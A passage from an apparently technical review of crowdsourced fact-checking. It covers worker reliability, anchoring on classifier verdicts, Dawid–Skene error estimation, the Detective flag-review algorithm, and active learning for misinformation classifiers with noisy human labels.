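Workers agreed with one another somewhat more about COVID-19 than about the older political statements, with alphas of 0.15 to 0.30. This may not be because of the subject, since the COVID-19 task also required a written justification of at least 15 words and many of its statements had been in the news. The Australian statements in the preregistered study are better evidence that the material matters. American workers overrated statements by Labor politicians by 0.51 and those by Liberal politicians by only 0.08. Few of the workers can have had strong loyalties to either party, so the difference was probably due to something about the statements themselves, such as how plausible they sounded.

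In the repeated COVID-19 experiment, workers agreed with PolitiFact less in July and August than in May and June, although the delay might have been expected to help as evidence accumulated and false stories were debunked. Soprano attributes the decline to the workers. The average time they spent on a statement fell from 222 seconds in May to 140 in August. On the 24 statements inspected by hand, answers with an irrelevant link and no real justification rose from 27 of 186 in May to 166 of 220 in August.

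Errors among workers who came back for a second round stayed stable over the months, and in August these workers spent 213 seconds on each statement. Inviting the same people again therefore seems to reduce careless answers, although those who accept may have been more diligent from the start. La Barbera and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the time between a statement and its rating can have a major effect. Soprano's later analysis does not support this, because the delay was the same for new and returning workers, but only the new ones got worse.

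### When people see the machine's answer first

In all these experiments except the one with machine-written explanations, workers judged without help from a model. Workers who check flags may know what the classifier decided, and a wrong decision can then mislead them. *Believe it or not* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018) measured this anchoring with a system that collected news articles about a claim. One classifier predicted whether each headline supported or denied the claim. A second combined those predictions with the reputation of each source to estimate whether the claim was true. Each classifier was right about 70% of the time.

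In the main experiment, 113 Mechanical Turk workers judged five claims on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". All saw the headlines and sources, and about half also saw the predictions for each. After answering, everyone saw the system's verdict on the claim and could change their answer.

The classifier wrongly labeled eight of ten headlines as supporting a false claim that Tiger Woods was serving a suspension for a failed drug test, probably because headlines about Woods in its training data had supported a different story. People who saw those predictions made larger errors than people who saw only the headlines. Across all five claims, errors grew with the number of wrong predictions shown (p = 0.014) and shrank with the number of correct ones, though the second effect was smaller and less certain (p = 0.064). If the reported coefficients are log-odds, the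 default in the software used, eight wrong predictions raise the odds of a larger error by about 84%.

The system's verdict then changed people's answers again, making them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Those who had not seen the earlier predictions changed their answers more. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only five claims. Some workers may also have copied the system to save time, which would damage a crowd check as much as copying it out of trust.

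When checkers repeat the flag instead of judging for themselves, they miss more of the mistaken flags they are there to catch. If three in ten judgments repeat the flag and the rest are right 70% of the time, a checker is right on 79% of correct flags but only 49% of mistaken ones. The five-person majority then upholds about 75 of the 80 correct flags and 41 of the 80 mistaken ones, so precision drops from 84% to 64%. A larger crowd would do worse on the mistaken flags, because each member is more likely to be wrong than right about them.

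As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues also gave some participants sliders for changing the system's predictions about headlines and sources, so that they could see how those predictions affected its verdict. These participants scored a little higher in a betting game on the same claims, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). A simpler precaution is to hide the flag until the person has answered, and to count that first answer.

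Explanations written by language models can improve people's judgments when the model is usually right. Soprano describes an experiment with E-BART, a model that labels a claim and writes a sentence or two of justification. Ten workers judged each claim. Their majority was right on 83% of claims with no explanation, 90% with E-BART's explanations, and only 65% with the reference explanations from the dataset. The 65% result is hard to account for, which is a reason to be cautious about the 90%. Soprano also did not report separate results for the claims that E-BART got wrong, which would show whether workers were anchored to its answers.

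*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes a preregistered randomised experiment in which participants saw political headlines with fact-checking information from ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers measured which headlines participants believed and would share, and concluded that this information can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

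Hiding the verdict may not keep workers' judgments independent if a model prepares the evidence. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) studies workers who judge claims using model-written summaries. Summaries save reading time, but if one omits the decisive fact, everyone who relies on it misses that fact.

### When workers ask a language model themselves

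Even if an operator hides the flag, a worker can paste the post into a chatbot and submit its answer. Suppose two of five checkers use the same model that raised the flag, and it gives them the same answer it gave before. The majority can then drop a mistaken flag only if the other three checkers are all right, which happens 34% of the time instead of 84%. It upholds about 78 correct flags and 53 mistaken ones, for a precision of 60%. The operator would see five votes, but two of them would be the model's output. If those verdicts become training labels, the classifier is partly learning from its own output.

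A different model does less harm. If it is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the flag and to the other checkers' errors, the five votes give the right answer 84.7% of the time. That is slightly better than five people working alone but below the 88.7% that two separate advisers of the same quality would give. Models trained on similar text may share mistakes, which would bring the result closer to the first case.

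The safeguards in the Udine experiments caught workers who clicked at random, but a worker using a chatbot would easily pass them. The chatbot could tell an obviously true statement from an obviously false one, supply a link and write 15 words of justification. In 2020, workers who pasted text from the page they cited were slightly more accurate than those who did not, presumably because they had at least opened the page. Text pasted from a chatbot is no evidence that the worker did so.

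Logs of searches and time spent would still help, as would test posts that common models are known to get wrong. If workers misjudge those posts far more often than others of similar difficulty, some of them are probably passing on a model's answer.

### Whether the crowd is more accurate than the model

As in the 2018 experiment, asking a crowd helps only where it is more likely to be right than the model. La Barbera and colleagues compare their crowd's 81.7% with published results for automatic methods on PolitiFact data, which range from 53.1% to 90.4%. Their crowd comes close to the best of those methods, while the crowds in the two earlier studies would have matched only the weakest. However, the two best methods date from 2019 and 2020, so their scores cannot come from the 2022 statements the crowd judged.

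E-BART offers a closer comparison, though the model and the workers still did not judge identical sets of claims. The model was right on about 87% of the claims in its test data that the evidence either supported or refuted. Workers were right on 83% without its explanations and 90% with them. Workers without the explanations would have made this model worse on average. The model had evidence from Wikipedia, while the task gave the workers only the claim.

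These systems are much weaker than current language models, and a small difference in accuracy changes what an operator should do. Suppose a crowd is right 82% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the crowd is right about a third of the time, so an operator who always sided with the crowd would lose accuracy. Against a model that is right 75% of the time, the same crowd would be right in 60% of disagreements. The stronger the model, the more the operator has to use the crowd only on posts where the model is unreliable, or overrule the model only when the vote is very one-sided.

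A fair comparison of crowd workers and a language model needs claims that appeared after the model's training data ended, since that data may include PolitiFact's verdicts on older statements. Workers and model also need the same access to the web, with published fact-checks hidden. Zeng and colleagues found that combining a language model with workers improved assessments, which suggests that the two do not always make the same mistakes. The useful measurement for an operator is how often each is right on the posts where they disagree, and it has to be repeated whenever the model changes.

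## Estimating how far each crowd member can be trusted

A majority vote gives a careful checker and a careless one the same weight. Weighting the COVID-19 workers by politics or reasoning score did little to improve their verdicts, but a person's past answers are more direct evidence of how far to trust them. Those answers are hard to score when nobody knows which posts are false. An operator can infer people's accuracy from how often they agree with one another, or pay experts to judge a small number of posts and compare the crowd's answers with theirs.

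### Estimating error rates without expert answers

The standard way to do without experts dates from 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed the method that SAMS later used. They describe each worker by a table of error rates, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls a confusion matrix. Each entry is the probability that the worker gives a certain answer when the post truly belongs to a certain class. A worker who leans towards "true" might have this table:

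| Worker's answer | When the post is false | When the post is true |
|---|---|---|
| "False" | 60% | 20% |
| "True" | 40% | 80% |

The table also shows how much evidence each answer provides. This worker says "false" three times as often about false posts as about true ones, so a "false" answer triples the odds that the post is false. A "true" answer only doubles the odds that the post is true.

With two classes, each worker's table contains two free numbers. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) gives the general count as L(L − 1) for L classes, or 30 per worker for PolitiFact's six ratings. The full model therefore often overfits small datasets. A simpler version gives each worker a single accuracy for all classes.

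If the true labels were known, anyone could count each worker's errors. If the error rates were known, anyone could calculate the probable labels. Since neither is known, the method alternates between them:

1. Give each post a provisional label, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each worker's answers with the provisional labels to estimate that worker's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability that each post is false, giving more weight to workers with low error rates.
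4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five people judge many posts, half of them false. Two of the five are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, on false and true posts alike, and they err independently. The majority verdict is right on 87.7% of posts. Measured against that verdict, the two more accurate people appear to be right 85.6% of the time and the other three 68.1%.

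Those first estimates are inaccurate, but they already change some verdicts. Take a post that both good workers call false and all three poor ones call true. The majority verdict is "true". With the estimated accuracies, the odds in favour of "false" are

(0.856/0.144)² ÷ (0.681/0.319)³ = 3.6 to 1.

If each post now takes its likelier label, the second comparison puts the good workers at 91% and the poor ones at 63%. The actual method keeps probabilities instead of settled labels, and with enough posts its estimates end up close to the true 90% and 60%. The odds in favour of "false" are then

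(0.9/0.1)² ÷ (0.6/0.4)³ = 81 ÷ 3.375 = 24 to 1.

The verdicts are now right on 92.7% of all posts, five percentage points more than the majority vote and slightly more than one good worker alone. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that this kind of fitted model amounts to a weighted vote. Here each good worker has a weight of 2.2, the logarithm of 9, and each poor worker has a weight of 0.4.

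### When most workers share an error

All this assumes that workers err independently once the true label is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. Under that assumption, agreement is a sign of accuracy. The two good workers in the example agree on 82% of posts, while any two poor workers agree on only 52%.

Now suppose that the three poor workers all copy their answers from one website, which is right 60% of the time. They always agree, so they form the majority on every post. In the first comparison, their estimated accuracy is 100% and that of each good worker is 58%. The new weights change no labels, so the calculation stops. A plain majority vote would also be right only 60% of the time, but Dawid–Skene gives its labels near-certain probabilities. An operator who used those probabilities to pick trustworthy training labels would keep the wrong labels along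 with the right ones.

The error tables can correct for workers' general tendency to overrate posts, but not for workers who believe the same false posts, as the COVID-19 workers tended to do. *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing* (2023) relaxes the assumption by letting a worker's chance of error vary with the difficulty of the task. This helps when a difficult post divides people, but not when nearly everyone accepts a false story, because the answers then look just like those for an easy true one.

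Telling the two cases apart requires further evidence. The bridging algorithm in Community Notes uses agreement between people who usually disagree. Expert verdicts are more direct evidence. If an expert judged 20 posts in the example, the three copiers would each be right on about 12 and each good worker on about 18.

### How Detective uses expert verdicts

In 2017 Facebook introduced a tool in Germany that let users report fake stories. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) presents Detective, an algorithm that uses such reports to select stories for an expert to check. It then uses each expert verdict to revise its estimates of users' accuracy. Facebook's later reputation scores for users rest on a similar idea. Detective does not use a story's text, so users do the flagging that a classifier does elsewhere in this field.

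Time is divided into rounds, such as days. New stories spread through the network, and some of the people who see a story flag it as fake. At the end of the round, the algorithm picks a fixed number of stories for an expert to review. The platform blocks those that the expert calls fake and lets the others keep spreading.

The algorithm describes each user by two probabilities, which apply when the user actually reads and judges a story:

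- α, the probability of leaving a true story unflagged
- β, the probability of flagging a fake one

Each user has two numbers because people err in different ways. A user who trusts everything has a high α and a low β, and one who suspects everything has the reverse. The designers add a third number, γ, for the probability that the user scrolls past a story without judging it, and so does not flag it. A user therefore flags fake stories at the rate f = (1 − γ)β and true ones at the rate t = (1 − γ)(1 − α).

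Bayes' rule turns these rates into a probability for each story. The starting odds come from ω, the share of all stories that are fake. Each user who flagged the story multiplies the odds by f/t, and each user who saw it and stayed silent multiplies them by (1 − f)/(1 − t):

odds of fake = ω/(1 − ω) × product of f/t over flaggers × product of (1 − f)/(1 − t) over silent viewers

If a user whose α and β are both 0.9 judges every story, a flag multiplies the odds by nine and silence divides them by nine. If the same user judges only one story in ten, f is 0.09 and t is 0.01. A flag still multiplies the odds by nine, but silence barely changes them, multiplying them by 0.92.

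The algorithm then multiplies the probability that a story is fake by the number of people who have yet to see it, and sends the highest-scoring stories to the expert. A story that is 30% likely to be fake and would reach another 10,000 people (a score of 3,000) goes ahead of one that is 90% likely to be fake and would reach another 2,000 (a score of 1,800).

Each verdict updates the record of everyone who saw the story, including those who did not flag it. The record holds four counts: fakes flagged, fakes missed, true stories flagged and true stories not flagged. If all values of f, the probability that a user flags a fake, are equally likely initially, a user who flagged three of four confirmed fakes has an estimated f of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.18. For a user who flagged 30 of 40, the estimate is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.07.

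Selective labels bias these records. A fake that nobody flags is unlikely to reach the expert, so the users who missed it are unlikely to have the miss counted against them. Suppose two users each independently flag half of all fakes, and the expert reviews only stories that at least one of them flagged. Each user will have flagged two thirds of the reviewed fakes, which overstates their true rate of one half.

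### Why some reviews serve only to learn about users

An algorithm that always acts on its best current estimate of each user can permanently miss a very good flagger. Suppose that Anna and Ben each flag one story a day, half of all stories are fake, and the expert has time for one review a day. Anna is known to be right 51% of the time. Ben is new and is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. His flag has an estimated 50% chance of being right, so the expert reviews Anna's story every day and never finds out whether Ben is reliable. A single review of Ben's story would show this, with a 50% chance of finding that he is always right.

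Tschiatschek and colleagues use a two-user case like this to show that any algorithm relying on fixed estimates can fall behind one that knows every user's true error rates, by an amount that grows in proportion to time. Averaging over the uncertainty does not help, because the average for Ben is the same 50%.

Detective uses posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling. In each round it draws a random value for every user's error rates from the range that the user's record leaves plausible, then picks stories as though those values were correct. For Ben, the draw is "always right" half the time, and when it is, his story goes to the expert. A user with a long record gets nearly the same value in every draw, so the algorithm experiments less as it learns. Because the draw for a little-known user is sometimes favorable, some reviews end up testing that user, although the algorithm never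 labels them as tests.

For a simplified setting where a story has no value after one round, the designers prove that Detective's total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is of little practical use because it includes a constant that may grow exponentially with the number of users, so the case for the algorithm rests on simulations.

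### The simulations

The simulations used a real network of 4,039 Facebook users with 88,234 links between them, taken from a public research dataset. The researchers simulated everything else. In each of 100 rounds, 25 stories began to spread, about a fifth of them fake, and the expert reviewed five. The users were divided equally into three groups. Good users were right 90% of the time, indifferent users 50% and spammers 10%.

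The researchers compared Detective with five alternatives:

- Oracle, which knows which stories are fake
- Opt, which knows the users' true error rates
- Fixed-CM, which assumes that every user is right 60% of the time
- No-Learn, which ignores flags and picks the stories with the largest remaining audience
- Random

They scored each method by the number of people it saved from seeing a fake story, averaged over five runs. Detective came close to Oracle, and its results converged on Opt's as it learned about the users. No-Learn and Random did clearly worse. Detective still made good use of flags when few users judged stories.

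To test the effect of malicious users, the researchers included only good users and spammers and varied the mix from all spammers to all good users. Fixed-CM did worse as the share of spammers rose. Detective remained effective even when spammers were the majority.

That result is less surprising than it sounds, because a person who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time. Once expert verdicts show that someone is usually wrong, the algorithm can reverse their answers. The test left out indifferent users, whose answers carry no information. It also gave the expert generous capacity, with five reviews in each round for about five new fake stories.

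To help a fake story spread, a real manipulator would lie selectively. They can flag other fakes honestly to build up a good record, then stay silent about that story. Suppose five such accounts appear to judge every story they see with 90% accuracy. Their silence would reduce the odds that the story is fake by a factor of 59,049, and the expert would probably never see it. If the same accounts appeared to judge only one story in ten, their silence would lower a 50% chance that the story is fake to about 40%. Flagging a true story does less damage in this design, because it can only waste an expert's time. The experiments did not test selective lying, because the simulated spammers had a fixed error rate.

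They also assumed that many users are good at spotting fake news, which matters because Detective can find good flaggers only if they exist. Yet Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn by Freeman (2017), which found only a small number of people with a lasting skill at reporting fake accounts. Results for news are no more encouraging. In *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), ordinary people and professional fact-checkers judged 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication, producing 12,883 evaluations. CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the study, concludes in its summary, *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?* (2021), that ordinary users are probably not a workable solution, even when machine-learning models combine their answers.

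It is also unclear how well this approach scales. In a network of 4,039 people, 500 expert reviews can provide a good deal of information about most users. But on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, a typical user may see few stories that an expert has reviewed, so their estimated accuracy will stay close to the starting assumption.

Researchers could answer some of these questions with records of real reporting. *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System* (Zhao and Hu, 2025) analysed eleven million public moderation cases from the Chinese social network Weibo, covering 2012 to 2021. To replay Detective on such data, researchers would also need to know who saw each post without reporting it, and platforms seldom publish that information.

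### Models that weigh people and a classifier together

Neither Dawid–Skene nor Detective uses the content of the post. The same kind of calculation can include a classifier's output, treated as one more rater with its own error rates, and three groups have built models that do this.

*An Interpretable Joint Graphical Model for Fact-Checking from Crowds* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018) used 300 claims and 2,595 news headlines about them from the Emergent dataset. Journalists had labelled each claim true, false or unknown, and each headline as for the claim, against it or merely reporting it. The researchers asked five Mechanical Turk workers about each headline's stance, but not about whether the claim was true.

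Their model estimates a headline's stance by combining its wording, the workers' answers weighted by Dawid–Skene tables, and the stance expected of a source with that reputation given how likely the claim is to be true. It estimates the truth of the claim from the stances of all the sources. An uncertain stance can therefore become clearer when other outlets' stances settle whether the claim is true.

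The baseline handled each step separately, with one classifier for stance, another for truth, and ordinary Dawid–Skene for the workers' answers. Since both systems had the crowd's labels, the comparison measures the benefit of estimating everything together. The joint model did better, by margins that Nguyen and colleagues call modest but significant. The test set contained only 60 claims, and they found accuracy on claims so erratic that they scored the predicted probabilities instead. They saw a consistent improvement on a larger set of 4,486 Snopes claims.

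In a separate experiment, the system requested workers' answers about headlines in the test set, favouring uncertain claims and sources whose reputation counted most. The extra answers tended to improve predictions of both stance and truth, but the overall benefit was small. Weighting workers' answers also cannot correct a mistake that all of them make. The headline "Iraqi Official Accuses ISIS Of Harvesting Organs To Finance Operations" reports an accusation without endorsing it, and the journalist labelled it that way, but all five workers said it supported the claim.

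*Combining Crowd and Machine Intelligence to Detect False News on Social Media* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents CAND, a system that uses signals people already produce, namely their responses to a story and their reports of it. CAND extracts judgments from these signals and from features of the news itself, then combines them with a Bayesian model that needs no labelled stories for this step. It outperformed the benchmark methods on data from Weibo and Twitter, and Wei and colleagues also describe it as robust to deliberate manipulation. The model assumes that the machine's judgment and the crowd's each depend separately on whether the story is true. If a polished style misleads both, the model will count one mistake as two pieces of evidence, as Dawid–Skene does with workers who copy from the same website.

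Chai, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Fake News on Social Media*, add an estimate of how sure each side is. They used 1,900 Weibo stories, 969 of them fake, and 9,697 comments by 1,702 users. Three annotators judged from the comments whether each user believed the story. About 82% of the comments were supportive, although about half the stories were fake, so a majority vote of commenters was barely better than guessing.

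A language model classifies the story many times with different parts of its network switched off at random, and the spread of the answers indicates how uncertain it is. Each user gets a reliability score, and the crowd's estimate is the share of users who doubt the story, weighted by these scores. That estimate counts as more certain when more people have commented. A small neural network then combines the model's estimate with the crowd's.

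The initial reliability score rewards users for being right where others were wrong. A correct judgment earns 1/d points, where d is the share of commenters who judged the story correctly, and the user's score is the average over all stories they commented on. Under this rule, a habitual sceptic can score nearly as well as an expert. Suppose half the stories are fake, one commenter in five doubts each fake, and almost nobody doubts the true ones. A perfect judge then scores about 3. Someone who calls everything fake scores about 2.5, despite being right only half the time, and someone who believes everything scores about 0.5. Estimating each user's error rates separately for true and fake stories, as Detective does, would identify the sceptic.

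Chai and colleagues adjust the scores to fit the labelled training stories, and this correction is essential. Most of their accuracy figures are whole multiples of 1/128, so the test probably covered 128 stories.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of commenters | 58.59% | 75 |
| Crowd part of the model | 74.22% | 95 |
| Full model without the correction | 85.16% | 109 |
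| Machine part of the model | 87.50% | 112 |
| Soft voting (average of predicted probabilities) | 89.06% | 114 |
| Full model | 89.84% | 115 |

Adding the crowd's responses without the correction made the result less accurate than the machine's alone. Once corrected, the responses raised the number of stories classified correctly by about three, and the elaborate merging step got about one more right than a plain average did. Either difference could easily be due to chance. Estimating the machine's uncertainty raised its accuracy from 84.38% to 87.50%, or about four stories, so it helped at least as much as the crowd did. Chai and colleagues compared their method with ten others that use crowd responses, but not with CAND, which is one of the closest to theirs in purpose.

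The crowd's comments also take time to become useful. When the researchers added comments in the order people posted them, the combined model at first did worse than the machine alone, because a few early comments are poor evidence. It was clearly better only from about an hour after publication. By then a popular story may have reached much of its audience, although a story with few comments has usually reached few people.

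## What retraining on human labels does to a misinformation classifier

A retrained classifier can assess a post as soon as it appears, whereas a system that weighs readers' comments has to wait for them. To measure the effect of retraining, researchers score a classifier before and after it learns from newly labelled posts. Most of these experiments use a dataset that already has labels instead of asking people to label posts. The researchers hide the labels and reveal each one when the program requests it. Because a crowd gets some labels wrong, these tests only show how much a classifier improves when every label is correct.

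### Choosing which posts to label

An active-learning program begins with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. It trains a classifier on the labelled set, applies it to the pool, requests labels for the posts that seem most useful, and retrains the classifier with the newly labelled posts added. The cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

*Applying Human-in-the-Loop to construct a dataset for determining content reliability* (Bonet-Jover, Sepúlveda-Torres and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two broad strategies for choosing which posts people label. Uncertainty sampling selects posts near the classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes from "true" to "false". Diversity sampling selects posts unlike those the classifier has learned from.

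Three measures of uncertainty are common. Least confidence is one minus the probability of the most likely class, margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and entropy is −Σ p log p over all classes. The choice between them matters only with three or more classes. With just "false" and "true", all three rank posts the same way, by how close the probability of "false" is to 50%.

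Choosing either the most uncertain or the most unusual posts for labelling can waste labels. The fifty most uncertain posts may all be versions of one rumour, and the most unusual posts may have little in common with those the classifier processes later. *CoALFake* (Sallami, Aïmeur and Brassard, 2026) combines the two strategies. It groups similar articles into clusters, gives small clusters extra weight, and requests labels for the most uncertain articles in each.

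A model can also help people label faster. Bonet-Jover and colleagues had real annotators mark reliable and unreliable content in Spanish news with a model's help, which cut annotation time by almost 64%. But annotators who see a model's suggestions may anchor on them.

### What correct labels add

*Active Learning for Rumor Identification on Social Media* (Farinneya, Abdollah Pour and colleagues, 2021) used labelled tweets about the Charlie Hebdo shooting, the Ferguson unrest and the Sydney siege from an existing dataset, PHEME. The classifier had to identify rumours, meaning claims that readers could not yet verify, so a correct classification does not show whether a claim is true. It started with 20 labelled tweets about an event and selected 50 more at a time from a pool of between 571 and 1,039 tweets.

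The best basic combination was logistic regression on top of a language model pretrained on tweets. Its F1 scores, averaged over the three events, were:

| Share of the pool labelled | Most uncertain tweets first | Tweets in random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| 25% | 76.6 | 74.5 |
| 50% | 78.6 | 76.4 |
| 75% | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 78.5 | 78.5 |

Labels for the first quarter of the pool, about 185 tweets per event, raised F1 by almost 14 points even when the program chose the tweets at random. Choosing uncertain tweets instead added another two points, so most of the gain came from having any labels about the event. Selection mattered more for some other classifiers, adding nine points for one of them, a Gaussian process.

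For the Sydney siege, the researchers chose which tweets to label using a rule that mixed uncertain and random ones. With a quarter of the pool labelled, recall had risen from 55% to 75% and precision from 66% to 74%. Retraining can therefore raise both precision and recall, whereas checking flags can only lower recall.

Labels from other events helped much less. When the classifier started with all the labelled tweets about other events instead of 20 about the new one, its F1 was 50.1 before it received any new labels and only 71.0 after it had received them all. The old tweets still outnumbered the new ones and biased the classifier towards patterns that did not apply to the new event. An operator who adds each week's verdicts to a large archive may see the same effect. Farinneya and colleagues suggest giving some training items more weight than others.

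Two later studies also report good results from few labels. In *Benchmarking Active Learning Techniques*, Flesca, Gagliardi and colleagues compared six methods for choosing which articles to label, again using stored labels. On political news, a classifier trained on 280 labels chosen by entropy was 91.5% accurate, compared with 89.0% for one trained on 480. On celebrity news, accuracy was 74.0% with 280 labels and 75.0% with 3,492. The political classifier trained on 480 labels was tested on only 60 articles, so the 2.5-point difference amounts to one or two articles. The study also didn't test random selection, so it is unclear whether any 280 labels would have done as well.

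Flesca and colleagues rank entropy above least confidence. But with two classes, both rules choose the same articles for a given classifier, so any difference between their results comes from chance, such as the choice of the first 100 articles. Small differences between the other methods may also come from chance.

In *Few Labels with Active Learning*, Alalawi, Alsuhaibani and colleagues (2025) applied margin sampling to four multilingual benchmark datasets and reported competitive results with few labels. They say their study is the first to try this on Arabic-language material. Since these are benchmarks, the labels presumably came with the datasets here too.

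### Updating a classifier event by event

A platform's classifier has to adapt to a series of events without forgetting earlier ones. *Lifelong Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five PHEME events in chronological order and five periods from another dataset, Twitter16. The system pairs a small classifier with a large language model. When an event begins, it requests labels for the 10% of posts least like those it already has, then for posts where the classifier's prediction is uncertain or the two models' predictions differ. To limit forgetting, it keeps up to 400 labelled posts from past events and includes them in each round of training.

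The labels come from the datasets. In PHEME, "fake" seems to mean "rumour", since Zhou and colleagues count 42% of the Sydney tweets as fake and Farinneya and colleagues count 43% as rumours.

| Share of posts labelled | Accuracy on PHEME | Accuracy on Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| 15% | 81.8% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 82.5% | 88.2% |

The system's advantage was largest when labels were scarce. With 5% of PHEME labelled, it beat two rival systems by more than four points, but with 20% both rivals were slightly more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues replaced active learning with random labelling, accuracy on PHEME fell by 1.6 to 2.0 points, close to the two points that selection added in the 2021 study.

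Some of the improvement comes from training on the system's own guesses, which it uses as labels when the two models agree and the classifier is at least 85% confident. In the first Twitter16 period, the classifier's accuracy rose from 80.2% in the first round to 88.1% in the third, then fell to 86.1% by the fifth. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong guesses that entered the training data in the later rounds.

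### Paying people to correct a machine's labels

In CoALFake, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, labels all the training articles, and people correct only the labels that look wrong. Sallami and colleagues then train a separate classifier on the resulting labels. They used articles about politics, celebrities and health, and took the corrections from the datasets' own labels instead of asking people.

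| Share of labels redone by "people" | F1, politics | F1, celebrities | F1, health | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 80.3 | 89.1 | $9 |
| 20% | about 93 | about 93 | about 95 | $123 |
| All | 94.9 | 94.2 | 96.0 | $576 |

The first fifth of the corrections cost about $113 and raised F1 by roughly 6 to 16 points. The rest cost another $453 and added one or two points. These gains are the most a crowd could achieve, because the stand-in for the crowd never makes a mistake. If a crowd relabeled a fifth of the training set and was wrong on 16% of articles, as in the 2018 Swiss experiment, about 3% of the whole set would get wrong labels. The share would probably be higher, because the articles that a machine mislabels may be hard for people too.

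### When a real crowd supplies the labels

Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, using labels from workers on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. None of the tasks concerned misinformation. Workers sorted news articles into four topics, consumer complaints into six financial products, and film plots into four genres. Nine or ten people labelled all 3,000 items in each set, and they could decline to answer. On average, they were right on 74% of the news articles, 79% of the complaints and 57% of the film plots.

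The researchers started a classifier with 500 correct labels, then ran ten rounds of active learning in which each request returned a real worker's answer. More accurate workers cost more. After each round, the researchers scored the classifier on 10,000 items with correct labels.

They compared eight methods. Four choose items at random or by a standard active-learning rule, then assign each item to a random worker. Two, CEAL and ImpOr, try to match each item with the best worker. The last two, ActiveLab and Incremental, can assign the same item to several workers.

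Ordinary uncertainty sampling lost its advantage. On the complaints, selection by entropy did not differ reliably from random selection (p = 0.47). On the news articles it did poorly, especially with larger budgets. The researchers' counts of correct labels suggest a reason:

| | Random selection | Entropy selection | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 71% | 66% | 77% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% | 72% |
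| Film plots | 57% | 50% | 74% |

Each figure is the share of selected items that received a correct label. In all three sets, workers more often mislabelled or declined to label the items for which the classifier's predictions were uncertain. Active learning therefore sends workers the items they label least reliably. Researchers cannot detect this problem in experiments with stored labels, because those labels are as reliable for hard items as for easy ones.

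The methods that ask several people performed best overall, though none was best on every dataset. Incremental did best on the film plots, where workers were least accurate. It added only about four items a round, three of them correctly labelled, but still beat ImpOr, which added about 28, 13 of them correct. ActiveLab beat both on the complaints. On the news articles, ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr significantly outperformed the standard active-learning rules, but their lead over random selection could be due to chance (p between 0.08 and 0.13).

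Retraining also added little on the news articles. The accuracy of ImpOr, one of the best methods there, rose from about 88.6% to just above 89%. The classifier had already learned most of what it could from the 500 correct labels it started with. When Totakura and colleagues started ActiveLab with 50 or 100 labels instead, accuracy rose over the rounds. Crowd labels seem to help most when a classifier has little else to learn from, such as at the start of a news event.

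The researchers also replaced the human annotators with ten machine-learning models. The models were 56% to 83% accurate, a range that includes the average human worker's accuracy, but the classifier's performance mostly stayed level or got worse when it was retrained on their labels. All ten models were trained on the same starting labels, so they probably shared many errors with one another and with the classifier.

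### How label errors move the decision boundary

The number of wrong labels matters less than how they are distributed between the two classes. Let η be the true probability that a post with certain features is false. Let a be the share of false posts that the crowd labels true, and b the share of true posts that it labels false. A post receives the label "false" either because it is false and the crowd is right, or because it is true and the crowd is wrong:

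P(label is "false") = (1 − a)η + b(1 − η) = b + (1 − a − b)η

A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict this quantity instead of η. If it flags posts above 50%, it flags a post when

b + (1 − a − b)η > 0.5, or η > (0.5 − b)/(1 − a − b).

When both error rates equal e, the right-hand side is (0.5 − e)/(1 − 2e), which is 0.5 for any e below 0.5. The ideal classifier therefore flags the same posts as it would with perfect labels, so with enough training data a classifier can become more accurate than its labels. CoALFake may be an example. When Sallami and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly whether articles were fake, its F1 was 73 on politics and 61 on the other two subjects. Classifiers trained on its uncorrected labels scored 77, 80 and 89. The comparison may be unfair, because the labelling prompt included five similar articles with their correct labels.

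Labeling errors slow learning even when both classes have the same error rate, e. They multiply the difference between a post's learned probability and 50% by 1 − 2e, and a smaller difference takes more data to detect. Near the decision boundary, the classifier needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are wrong.

Unequal errors move the boundary itself. Since crowds tend to overrate truth, suppose that they label 35% of false posts true and only 5% of true posts false. The learned probability is 0.05 + 0.6η, and the boundary is

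η > (0.5 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.35 − 0.05) = 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

The retrained classifier flags only posts that are more than 75% likely to be false.

| True probability that the post is false | Probability the classifier learns | Flagged at 50%? |
|---|---|---|
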